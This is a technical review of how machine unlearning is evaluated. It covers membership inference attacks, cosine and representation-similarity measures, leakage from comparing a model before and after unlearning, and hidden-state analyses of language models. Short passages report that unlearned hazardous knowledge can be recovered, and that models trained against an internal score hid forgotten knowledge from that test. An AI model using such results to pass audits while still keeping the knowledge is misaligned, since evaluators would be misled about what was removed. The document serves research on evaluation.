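All the measures can also agree and still mislead. After gradient ascent in Kim and colleagues' experiment, feature similarity to the original model, forget accuracy and feature quality were all low, which would look like thorough erasure to someone who hadn't checked the retained classes. Disagreements between the similarity score and relearning are the hardest to interpret, because relearning speed also depends on the head, the optimiser and any damage to the rest of the network.

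## Comparison with membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in a network's training data. It is most useful in record unlearning, where forget accuracy and probes reveal little. Membership can also be sensitive in itself. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained on the clinical records of people with one disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient has the disease.

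### Setting a threshold and choosing a target

Networks tend to be more confident about records they trained on, and the simplest attack relies on this. The tester runs known members (retained records) and non-members (test records) through the unlearned network and notes the probability it gives to each correct label. The tester then picks the threshold that best separates the two groups, applies it to the forget set and counts how many forgotten records fall on the member side. Some versions use the loss or the entropy of the predicted probabilities instead.

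Suppose the best threshold is a confidence of 0.9, which 90% of retained pictures and 60% of test pictures exceed. The attack then correctly classifies 90% of members and 40% of non-members, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 65%. A network retrained without the forgotten pictures should exceed the threshold on about 60% of them, as it does on test pictures, so 60% is the target for unlearning. If 85% exceed it, the unlearned network still responds to many of them as it does to training pictures.

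A rate of 5% would also be a failure, because an attacker could reverse the rule and label every picture with a confidence below 0.9 as forgotten. This would correctly label 95% of the forgotten pictures and mislabel 40% of the unseen ones, for a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. The forgotten pictures would then be easier to identify than ordinary members.

Many papers, including Yong and colleagues', still treat the lowest membership inference rate as the best. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes one evaluation that counts every forgotten record labelled "non-member" as a success, while others compare the rate with a retrained network's.

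Kurmanji and colleagues avoid the problem by training the attack to separate forgotten records from test records, which should look alike after unlearning. They train it on half of the forgotten records and an equal number of test records, then measure its accuracy on the remaining halves. The attack can learn that the model has unusually low confidence on forgotten records, so it detects unlearning that went too far. The target accuracy is 50%, provided the forgotten and test records were alike to begin with.

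When the forget set is small, the correct accuracy for a membership inference attack may not be 50%. *RULER* used a forget set of ten records from a dataset of German credit applications, and the attack was right 70% of the time on a retrained network that had never seen those records. After unlearning with NegGrad+, the attack's accuracy was 64%, which is closer to 50% but further from the retrained network's 70%.

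The result also depends on what the tester knows and how they summarise it. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an auditor, who can tune the attack with the true membership labels, from an outside attacker, who can't. The outsider has to tune it on shadow networks, which imitate the target but are trained on data the attacker chose. Balanced accuracy can also hide serious harm to a few people. If an attack identifies 50 of 1,000 forgotten records with certainty and guesses at random on everything else, its balanced accuracy is only about 51%, but those 50 people have no protection. Chen, Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly flags only, for example, 0.1% of non-members.

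### Why average attacks overstate privacy

A single confidence threshold for all records doesn't account for some being harder to classify than others. A network may give a typical cat picture a confidence of 0.99 whether or not the picture was in its training set. An unusual cat picture may get 0.3 from networks that never trained on it and 0.8 from networks that trained on it and then unlearned it. A threshold of 0.9 would label the unusual picture a non-member in both cases, but a threshold of 0.55 for that picture alone would usually give the right answer.

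Hayes and colleagues' attack, U-LiRA, builds a separate rule for each record:

1. Train many shadow networks on data that includes the record, and unlearn it from each.
2. Train others without it.
3. For every network, convert the confidence p in the correct label to log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the first group and another to those from the second.
5. Compute the same value for the network under test and compare its likelihood under the two distributions.

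For example, suppose a record's values average 1 after unlearning and 3 in networks that never saw it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the network under test gives 1.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 to 0.20, so the attack assigns an 83% probability to "unlearned". This probability is high because the network is less confident about the record than it would be if it had never seen it.

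To test U-LiRA, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, each containing 200 images from one class. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and an average attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB, or after fine-tuning that pushes many weights towards zero, the average attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks close to safe because guessing would score 50%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so it would score roughly 58% to 62% where the average attack scored 54%.

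The average attack still ranked the methods in a similar order, so it is a reasonable way to compare them that takes little computation. It is much less suitable for assuring one person that a record is safe. Every method left some forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. Many methods also exposed retained pictures, and after NegGrad+ the attack did better on nearly 70% of them. Chance also affects the result, since Hayes and colleagues unlearned one picture from 100 networks that differed only in the order of the training batches, and U-LiRA missed it in ten of them.

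In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the language model PaLM 2 on data that included 100 random strings, then unlearned the strings for ten epochs. The attack was least successful after two epochs, but by the tenth it was as successful as it had been before unlearning. They attribute this to the strings' extremely large losses, which by then set them apart. The cosine similarity between features before and after unlearning would presumably have kept falling throughout, so the tenth epoch would have looked like the most thorough erasure.

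### Separating privacy from closeness to retraining

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, found a flaw in how U-LiRA compares networks that unlearned the record with retrained networks. Unlearning also changes how a network responds to records it was never trained on, so such a record may fit neither distribution.

The RULI attack instead makes two comparisons. To test privacy, it compares networks that unlearned the record with networks that never saw it but went through the same unlearning procedure for other records. To test closeness to retraining, it compares the networks that unlearned the record with retrained networks. A record can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a method lowers the network's confidence on all cat images equally, nobody can tell which of those images it unlearned, but the network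 still differs from a retrained one.

RULI also targets records that the original network memorised strongly, mixed into an otherwise random forget set. At a false-positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would find 1% of the unlearned records, it found at least 20% of them after gradient ascent with fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It found up to 54% of seven-token sequences unlearned from a language model. Naderloui and colleagues chose these records because they are hard to protect, so the rates apply to the most exposed people rather than to a typical deletion request.

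A mean before-and-after cosine is also an average over records, and it has no comparison group. A cosine version of U-LiRA would collect one record's cosines from many pairs of original and unlearned networks and many pairs of original and retrained networks, then check whether the two distributions differ. This would take as many shadow networks as U-LiRA does, so the cosine would lose its main practical advantage.

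Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to membership tests altogether, because an attack trained on retained and test records may be unreliable on forgotten records that resemble neither. They derive an upper bound on the attack's error that grows with this mismatch. The bound allows a large error but does not prove that one occurs, so their claim that the bias is unavoidable is too strong.

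The alternative compares features and needs no shadow networks. It treats the forgotten records' features as a mixture, with a share ρ distributed like those of non-members and the rest like those of members, and finds the ρ that best reproduces their covariance. A ρ of 1 counts as complete forgetting. But covariance doesn't change when every feature vector shifts by the same amount in the same direction, so unlearning could move the whole forget set into an empty region of the feature space, where it would be easy to detect, without changing ρ. A second version, which compares averages after a nonlinear transformation, can respond to such a shift. But it also limits ρ to values between 0 and 1, so ρ cannot show that the features resemble neither group's.

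### Four measures based on cosine

*RULER* tests whether networks that pass a membership test also have the right features. Write c(x) for the cosine between record x's representations in the unlearned and retrained networks, and c₀(x) for the cosine between its representations in the original and retrained networks. The first three measures are

M1 = mean of c(x) over the forget set,

M2 = M1 − median of c(x) over the retain set,

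M3 = mean of c(x) − c₀(x) over the forget set.

M1 measures how closely the unlearned network agrees with the retrained one. M2 adjusts M1 for how well the two networks agree on retained records, so its target is 0. M3 is positive if unlearning moved the forgotten records towards their positions in the retrained network.

M4 uses only the unlearned network. For each forgotten record, it takes the cosine similarity to the closest retained record, then computes the share of retained records whose similarity to their own closest retained neighbour is no higher. M4 is the average of these shares over the forget set. The target is 0.5, which means that forgotten records are about as close to the retained data as retained records are to one another. None of the four metrics is the cosine similarity between a record's features before and after unlearning.

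Suppose there are two forgotten records and five retained ones. After unlearning, the forgotten records' cosines with the retrained network are 0.990 and 0.980, so M1 is 0.985. Before unlearning they were 0.992 and 0.984, so M3 is −0.003. The retained records have cosines of 0.950, 0.990, 0.991, 0.995 and 0.996. Their median is 0.991, so M2 is −0.006. For M4, suppose the retained records' similarities to their closest neighbours are 0.98, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.90, and the forgotten records' are 0.97 and 0.99. The first forgotten record's similarity is higher than three of the five retained values and the second's is higher than all five, so M4 is (0.6 + 1.0)/2 = 0.8.

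### Passing the membership test with the wrong features

The main experiment used ten tabular datasets, such as census and medical records, and a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Each dataset had ten original networks, each paired with a retrained network with the same random seed. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB each removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the records, which gave 12 conditions with 100 runs each.

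All four methods passed the membership test in every condition. The attack's average accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 53.9%, and anything within five percentage points of 50% counted as a pass. On the retrained networks, the average accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 53.0%.

M2, however, was negative in all 12 conditions, so the forgotten records agreed less well with retraining than the retained records did. The gap was significant in ten conditions in the main statistical analysis, which allows for likely similarities between runs on the same dataset. The exceptions were gradient ascent with 1% and 5% of the records removed. Bad Teacher, tested separately, also passed the membership test and had a significantly negative M2 at all three sizes. M3 was negative on average too, so the forgotten records were closer to their retrained positions in the original networks than in the unlearned ones. But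 M3 is not adjusted for the retain set, so a drift of the whole network would also make it negative.

The gaps in M2 are small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.002. Because each pair of networks shared a seed, the original and retrained networks had an average cosine of 0.993, compared with 0.431 for retrained networks with different seeds. A drop of 0.001 from 0.993 is a turn of about half a degree. *RULER* does not demonstrate an exploitable risk for a classifier whose users see only its outputs.

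Most of the gaps also lose significance if the baseline is the retain set's mean, because poorly matched records can lower that mean. In the small example above, one such record, at 0.950, lowers the mean of the five retained cosines to 0.9844, so M2 would be +0.0006 instead of −0.006.

To check that M2 would be zero after perfect unlearning, *RULER* applied it to pairs of retrained networks, neither of which had trained on the forget set. Ten networks per dataset gave 45 pairs per dataset and 450 values in all, centred approximately on zero. This rules out a large built-in bias, but not one of 0.001. The paired networks had different seeds, so their features agreed far less than those of the networks in the main experiment, and these differences would make a tiny bias hard to see. Comparing retrained networks with the same starting weights but different dropout would be a closer check.

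A further test casts more doubt on M2. The main experiment updated each network on all its training data at once, whereas most people train on small batches. When the networks trained on batches of 128 records, M2 became positive for gradient ascent, fine-tuning and SCRUB, at about 0.006, and was not significantly different from zero for NegGrad+. The gap therefore seems too fragile to show that the forgotten data left a trace. A safer conclusion is that passing a membership test does not guarantee that a network's features match those of a retrained one. Yong and colleagues found the same with much larger differences.

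### Forgotten records pushed too far

On the ten tabular datasets, M4 was between 0.506 and 0.538, never significantly different from 0.5. Where it was higher, as on a breast-cancer dataset (about 0.60), the retrained networks had similar values. The correct target for M4 is therefore a retrained network's value, as it is for the membership rate.

M4 varied much more on images. The table gives its values for ResNet-18 before and after unlearning. In the first three columns, the forget set was a random 5% of 10,000 images. The last three columns use Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of public figures. There, the networks learned to classify gender from 4,324 photographs of 158 people, and the forget set contained every photograph of certain people.

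| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Faces, 1% removed | Faces, 5% removed | Faces, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| SCRUB | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

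NegGrad+ and SCRUB pushed the forgotten CIFAR and SVHN pictures away from the retained ones, which *RULER* calls over-displacement. An M4 of 0.03 means a typical forgotten picture was further from its nearest retained neighbour than about 97% of retained pictures were from theirs. These pictures had not stood out in the original network, so unlearning created the difference. Their before-and-after cosine would probably be low, and someone who reads a low score as erasure would count that in the method's favour. The effect depends on the architecture, since most methods left M4 near 0.5 in a smaller network with three convolutional layers.

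*RULER* interprets the high M4 values for faces as evidence that the original networks had memorised people's identities, and reports that no method brought M4 back to 0.5. That interpretation is doubtful because the forget set contained all of a person's photographs, so the nearest retained neighbour always showed somebody else. If a network grouped photographs by identity, it would keep that person apart from everyone else, and M4 would be low. A value of 0.94 means that the forgotten faces were unusually close to other people's faces, perhaps because the network found their gender easy to classify. The face results do not include M4 for a retrained network, which would help to settle this. They also come from only five seeds, too few for the statistical test to reach significance whatever the values.

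### How the change reveals deleted records

The attacks described so far examine the network only after unlearning. An observer who also queried it before unlearning can compare the two sets of outputs, which can reveal deleted records even if the deletion was perfect.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed that comparing a model's outputs before and after unlearning can reveal whether a record was deleted. They tested networks and simpler classifiers retrained from scratch after the deletion of a single record. Their attacker queries the original and retrained models and combines the two lists of class probabilities, either by placing them side by side or by taking their difference. One version uses only the Euclidean distance between the lists, which resembles a before-and-after similarity score. The attacker trains a classifier on shadow models to distinguish deleted records from records that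 were never in the training data.

The table compares this attack with ordinary membership inference on the original model. Each value is an area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model and data | Original model only | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census records | 0.497 | 0.882 |
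| Logistic regression, location check-ins | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The decision tree had barely overfitted, and ordinary membership inference did no better than chance on it, so the deletion request exposed a record that had been safe. However, the digit network leaked almost nothing, so the size of the leak depends heavily on the model and data.

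*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui et al., 2026) extends the attack to distinguish forgotten, retained and unseen records. It uses the probability of the correct label before unlearning, p, and after it, q. For example, a forgotten record might have p = 0.99 and q = 0.60, a retained one 0.99 for both, and an unseen one p = 0.60 and q = 0.62. The difference p − q separates the forgotten record (0.39) from the other two (0 and −0.02). The sum p + q then separates the retained record (1.98) from the unseen one (1.22).

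With ResNet-18 and retraining as the unlearning method, their attack correctly classified 92.5% of records on Tiny ImageNet, 80.0% on CIFAR-100 and 59.3% on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. These figures are overall F1 scores, which here equal accuracy, and guessing among the three groups would give 33%. On Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, forgotten records were easier to identify after retraining than after SCRUB, gradient ascent or a sparsity-based method. Fu and colleagues explain that approximate methods leave some of the data's influence in place, so forgotten records look more like retained ones. On CINIC-10, however, forgotten records were easier to identify after the sparsity-based method than after retraining. The results on the other two datasets still mean that good forgetting can conflict with resistance to this attack.

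### Similarity as a membership signal

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, connect leakage directly to similarity. They define the effect of unlearning on a set of records as

δ = 1 − (similarity of the network's behaviour before and after).

If δ were computed from features using cosine similarity, it would be 1 minus the similarity between the features before and after unlearning. They state that an observer gains membership information from seeing both networks if and only if δ has different distributions for members and non-members.

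The result is too strong as stated. If unlearning raises the confidence of every member by 0.1 and lowers that of every non-member by 0.1, the similarity may be the same for both groups, but the direction of the change reveals which examples are members. The proof of the converse needs the extra assumption that δ carries information not already available from one network. With that assumption, a difference in δ between members and non-members does leak membership.

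The experiments concern retained records, which a person might try to identify by requesting the deletion of their own data and comparing the original and retrained networks. When ResNet-18 was retrained without 5% of its CIFAR-10 training data, the change in the network's confidence distinguished retained records from unseen ones with a balanced accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 84.2% using the original network's confidence alone and 85.8% using the retrained network's. Confidence changed less on retained records than on unseen ones because both networks had memorised the retained records.

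Defences exist, but some make the model much less accurate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that publishing only the predicted label prevented their attack, but publishing only the highest probability did not. Xue and colleagues reduced their attack to near chance with differentially private training, but accuracy fell by 33 to 43 percentage points. Fu and colleagues found that dropout gave the best balance between accuracy and protection.

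All three groups measured outputs, so changes in hidden features may not leak as much. But some services provide feature vectors for search or for training other models, and their users could compute the before-and-after cosine themselves. Suppose that in record unlearning the forgotten cats score about 0.40 and unseen cats about 0.90. Anyone with both sets of features could pick out most of the forgotten cats with a threshold of 0.65. The low score would then be a privacy flaw, even if the method had thoroughly removed the information.

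Some difference in cosine between forgotten records and unseen records of the same category is unavoidable, because retraining also turns members into non-members and changes how the network represents them. To measure how much of the difference is excessive, a tester can use the before-and-after cosine as an attack and compute its AUC for separating the two groups, first with the unlearned network and then with a retrained one in its place. If the AUC is much higher for the unlearned network, the unlearning method has made the forgotten records easier to distinguish than retraining would.

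Class unlearning carries less of this risk. If a method changes the features of every airplane image, including images that were never in the training data, a low cosine similarity shows which class the network forgot but not which photographs it was trained on.

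## Hidden states in language models

A language model produces many vectors for each piece of text, whereas an image classifier has one penultimate vector per picture. The language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector called a hidden state for every token at every layer. A 32-layer model has 1,600 hidden states for a 50-token question, so the cosine similarity before and after unlearning depends on which ones the researcher compares.

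### Choosing tokens and layers

Most language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the question "Where was the author Jane Roe born?", the states at "Where was the author" contain nothing about Jane Roe, so a change in them isn't specific to her. The states from which the model predicts the answer are the most likely to matter. The model predicts each token from the state at the previous one. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) therefore measure the states from the token just before the answer to the answer's second-to-last token. They leave out stock phrases around the answer because a model can predict these without knowing the fact.

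*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) averages the hidden states over tokens at each layer. This makes the result less dependent on any one token, but it can hide a change that affects only a few tokens.

The original and unlearned models must process the same text, including the correct answer. If each wrote its own answer, their hidden states would differ because the words did. Some papers compare the written answers instead. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) computes its "cosine similarity" before and after unlearning using a separate network that turns each answer into a vector. This is a behavioural test, and its results had a correlation of 0.995 with those of a search for the forgotten keyword.

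The choice of layer matters differently in a transformer than in a convolutional network, because each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore have similar states. For example, if a layer adds a perpendicular vector a fifth as long as the current state, the cosine between the old and new states is 1/√1.04, or about 0.98. Low before-and-after scores at ten neighbouring layers are thus closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

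The running sum also carries changes forward to later layers. Suppose unlearning adds a perpendicular vector of length 5 at a layer where the states have length 10. The cosine between the states before and after unlearning is then 0.89 at that layer. States usually get longer in later layers. If they reach length 50 and no later layer has removed the added vector, the cosine rises to 0.995.

The hidden states of language models lie in a narrow cone, so the mismatched baseline can be extremely high. In ten chat models, Peleg and colleagues found average cosines of 0.867 to 0.999 between the hidden states for different questions about Harry Potter.

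### Doing without a retrained network

Since retraining a large language model is rarely practical, many researchers use TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors who do not appear in any model's pretraining data. They fine-tune one model on all the authors and another on all except those to be forgotten, and use the second as the retrained reference. However, a model may store facts from a short fine-tuning stage differently from facts repeated many times in pretraining. When the data to be forgotten comes from pretraining, researchers can usually compare the unlearned model only with the original.

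Xu, Yue and colleagues made this comparison in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. In their main experiments, they trained Yi-6B to forget research abstracts and computer code, and Qwen-2.5-7B to forget mathematics problems. They used six methods, including gradient ascent, random labels and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to treat the text to be forgotten as a rejected answer. Three of the six also used the retain set to limit damage. They then briefly fine-tuned each model to see whether the old behaviour returned.

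They measured four things at each layer:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between the first principal component of the hidden states in the original model and the first principal component in the unlearned model.
- PCA shift is the movement of the average hidden state along the original model's first two principal components. The mean PCA distance is the average length of this movement over all layers.
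- CKA compares how similarly the two models represent pairs of texts.
- Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to a weight, which indicates how strongly the predictions depend on that weight.

PCA similarity is the cosine between a layer's first principal components before and after unlearning, rather than between the two hidden states of each text. It can fall even if the states barely change. If the first two components have variances of 10 and 9.9, a slight disturbance can swap their order and reduce the similarity from 1 to 0. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so a value of −1 means the axis has not moved, although Xu and colleagues interpret it as a reversal.

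### Single and repeated unlearning

After one unlearning request, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's forget accuracy from 78.9% to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate. PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer, and brief fine-tuning on the forget set usually brought accuracy back to within about three points of the original. The high similarity correctly indicated that little had been lost, but it did not mean the unlearning was harmless, since gradient ascent also cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 54.0% or less.

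The results changed when Xu and colleagues made 100 unlearning requests one after another. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, with the PCA distances measured before relearning.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | Retain accuracy, unlearned | Retain accuracy, relearned | PCA distance, forget set | PCA distance, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
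| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 | 121.5 |

Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if accuracy also collapses on the retain set, and reversible if relearning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set. Forgetting was catastrophic at all three learning rates but irreversible only at the highest, where CKA was close to zero in most layers. A single unlearning request usually led to reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting.

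Xu and colleagues found only a tentative case of the ideal outcome, irreversible forgetting without catastrophe. They combined gradient ascent with training on the retain set and updated only the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell to 37.8% and relearning raised it only to 46.9%, while retain accuracy was 55.9% before relearning and 58.3% after. However, this relearning used retained texts. In the main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forgotten texts was enough to restore performance.

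At the two lower learning rates, the similarity measures were more informative than accuracy because they showed that a model with almost no remaining ability was still largely intact. The results at the highest learning rate give much less support to the idea that low similarity means erasure. The hidden states for the retained texts moved nearly as far as those for the forgotten texts, and the model lost its ability on both. Low similarity here indicates general destruction, as it did in the collapsed image classifiers that Kim and colleagues studied.

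Xu and colleagues also conclude that a large PCA distance predicts failed recovery. This holds in the table, but not across methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent produced a distance of 2.56 on the forget set, and relearning restored accuracy to 77.2%. NPO at a higher learning rate produced a distance of only 1.26, but relearning restored accuracy only to 43.6%. Distances are even harder to compare between models, partly because they depend on the length of the hidden states. Qwen3-14B had a distance of 25.9 while its forget accuracy was still 75.2%.

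### Methods that train hidden states to move

Some unlearning methods change the hidden states on purpose. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss as

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + β‖h(x_r) − h_o(x_r)‖²,

where h and h_o are the hidden states of the model in training and the original model at a chosen layer, x_f is a text to forget and x_r a text to retain. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c sets how long the new hidden states should be. The first term moves every forgotten text towards the same point, while the second, weighted by β, keeps retained texts in place.

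If the first term reaches its minimum, the before-and-after cosine at that layer is the cosine between the original hidden state and u. If u is drawn evenly from all directions, that value will be close to zero whatever the text was about. The low score shows that training reached its target, which the researcher could already tell from the loss.

If training reached the target exactly, forgotten texts would no longer differ at that layer, which is similar to what One-Point Contraction is designed to achieve in image classifiers. In practice, training leaves some differences, and a cosine near zero does not measure how much information they carry. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that is not meant to remove these differences, because its target is the original hidden state plus a random vector. If that vector is the same for every text,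 the change is a constant shift, which a new linear classifier can fully undo.

*KUDA* (2026) introduced a method whose loss pushes the cosine similarity between the original and current hidden states of forgotten texts from 1 towards 0. The reasoning is that later layers can no longer use a representation that has moved away from its original state. That may be true of the current layers, but further training can adapt them to the changed representation.

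Cosine similarity can still show that such methods failed to change the hidden states. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares two versions of a misdirection method on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. With a fixed random vector, the model's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new random vector at every step, the model did not unlearn, and its hidden states stayed closely aligned with the original ones because the updates cancelled out. The high cosine similarity explains why the second version failed, but a low cosine similarity cannot establish that the first version removed the knowledge.

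Xu and colleagues' results for RMU show that a large shift in hidden states does not establish erasure. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the mean PCA distance was 10.7 on the forget set and 3.8 on the retain set, a more targeted shift than with gradient ascent. Forget accuracy fell to 22.1% but rose to 78.5% after relearning, almost exactly its original level. Similarly, Łucki and colleagues reported in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that they could recover most of the hazardous capabilities that unlearning had supposedly removed.

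### What happens when a score becomes the target

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested whether a useful internal score stays useful once a model trains against it. Their score, J-Access, is based on words decoded from hidden states rather than on cosine similarity. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten TOFU author without naming the author, translated hidden states from the middle and later layers into words, and checked whether part of the name appeared among the ten highest-ranked tokens. They scaled the result so that the original model scores 1 and a model trained without those authors scores 0.

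Across 398 publicly available unlearned models, the median score was 0.69. Among the models that were later retrained, higher scores went with faster recovery, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between the score and the number of training steps needed. The score was much worse at predicting which individual facts would return. Its main version ranked a fact that returned above one that stayed forgotten 50.4% of the time, which is about chance level.

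Song and colleagues then added a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning loss. With the strongest penalty, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten facts that came back after relearning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. They conclude that the model learned to hide the knowledge from the test. The size of the increase is uncertain because they did only three training runs per setting, and the models' general ability also fell slightly, but the penalty clearly did not make forgetting more durable.

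The before-and-after cosine is probably easier to lower in this way than J-Access. Any change of direction lowers the cosine, even one that leaves all the information in place, whereas J-Access at least tests for the forgotten name. Measuring at a layer not included in the loss only partly solves the problem, because the running sum carries the trained change into later layers.

### Deprecated code

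Developers of programming libraries regularly deprecate functions, advising against their use before possibly removing them. A code model that learned the old functions will keep suggesting them, which is a practical reason to make it unlearn them. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) measures success by whether the model, when completing code, suggests deprecated functions less often and their replacements more often. That test suits a programmer who only wants current code, but it cannot show whether the model still represents the old usage.

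*Suppression is not Deletion*, an ICML 2026 paper, also examines hidden states. It covers four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent with protection for retained data, on code models with about 7 billion parameters. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes could still separate deprecated from current usage about as well as in the original model. A small amount of fine-tuning brought the deprecated suggestions back in two model families and for two libraries.

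The probe result is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning result. Deprecated and current functions often have different names, so a probe may tell them apart by spelling alone, even in a model that never learned which was outdated. The return of the old suggestions is harder to explain by spelling, but showing how much of that return was new learning would require a comparison with a model that had never seen the library.

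### Does similarity predict recovery?

No study seems to have tested whether the cosine similarity between a model's hidden states before and after unlearning, computed for each text and then averaged, predicts how easily the forgotten knowledge returns. The closest evidence concerns PCA similarity and CKA.

Peleg and colleagues calculated Xu and colleagues' measures for up to 54 combinations of three models, three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare) and five unlearning methods or none. They compared the values with the success of four attacks, three that try to bring the knowledge back and one that tests membership. Only three of the 12 correlations were significant after correction for multiple tests:

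| Measure | Attack | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Steering the activations | +0.43 |
| PCA similarity | Examples in the prompt | +0.38 |
| CKA | Adversarial text added to the prompt | +0.37 |

As expected, attacks recovered more knowledge from models that stayed more similar to the original. But the correlations are modest, and no measure predicted the success of every attack. PCA similarity had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11) with the success of steering, and PCA shift did not reliably predict the success of any attack. The attacks are also imperfect tests of remaining knowledge, since the adversarial text had no success on the original models, which still had all their knowledge.

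Lee, Kim and Jo tested 20 measures of unlearning on versions of a small Llama model. In one test, they used each measure to distinguish 30 models trained on the TOFU authors to be forgotten from 30 that were not. Given one model from each group, centered kernel alignment (CKA) with a retrained model ranked the two correctly 64.8% of the time, the lowest of the 20 measures. CKA also performed worst overall, mainly because relearning changed it very differently in unlearned and retrained models.

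Their own measure, the Unlearning Depth Score, was right 97.1% of the time. To compute it, they copy hidden states from the unlearned model into the original, measure how much worse the original becomes at predicting the forgotten answer, and compare this drop with the drop caused by hidden states from a retrained model. A score of 0 means the answer is still fully readable, and a score of 1 means it is no more readable than after retraining. In Song and colleagues' experiments, two groups of models with scores of 0.97 and 0.99 recovered at most 2.5% of the forgotten facts, while groups with scores of 0.34 and 0.17 recovered 80.0% and 69.5%, respectively.

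This score measures whether the original model can still use the hidden states, which is closer to what erasure means than how far they rotated. However, a change of coordinates can raise the score without erasing the knowledge. If unlearning rotated every hidden state, the original model could no longer decode the answer, but a new classifier still could. The score also requires a retrained model, so it can rarely be used for knowledge from pretraining.
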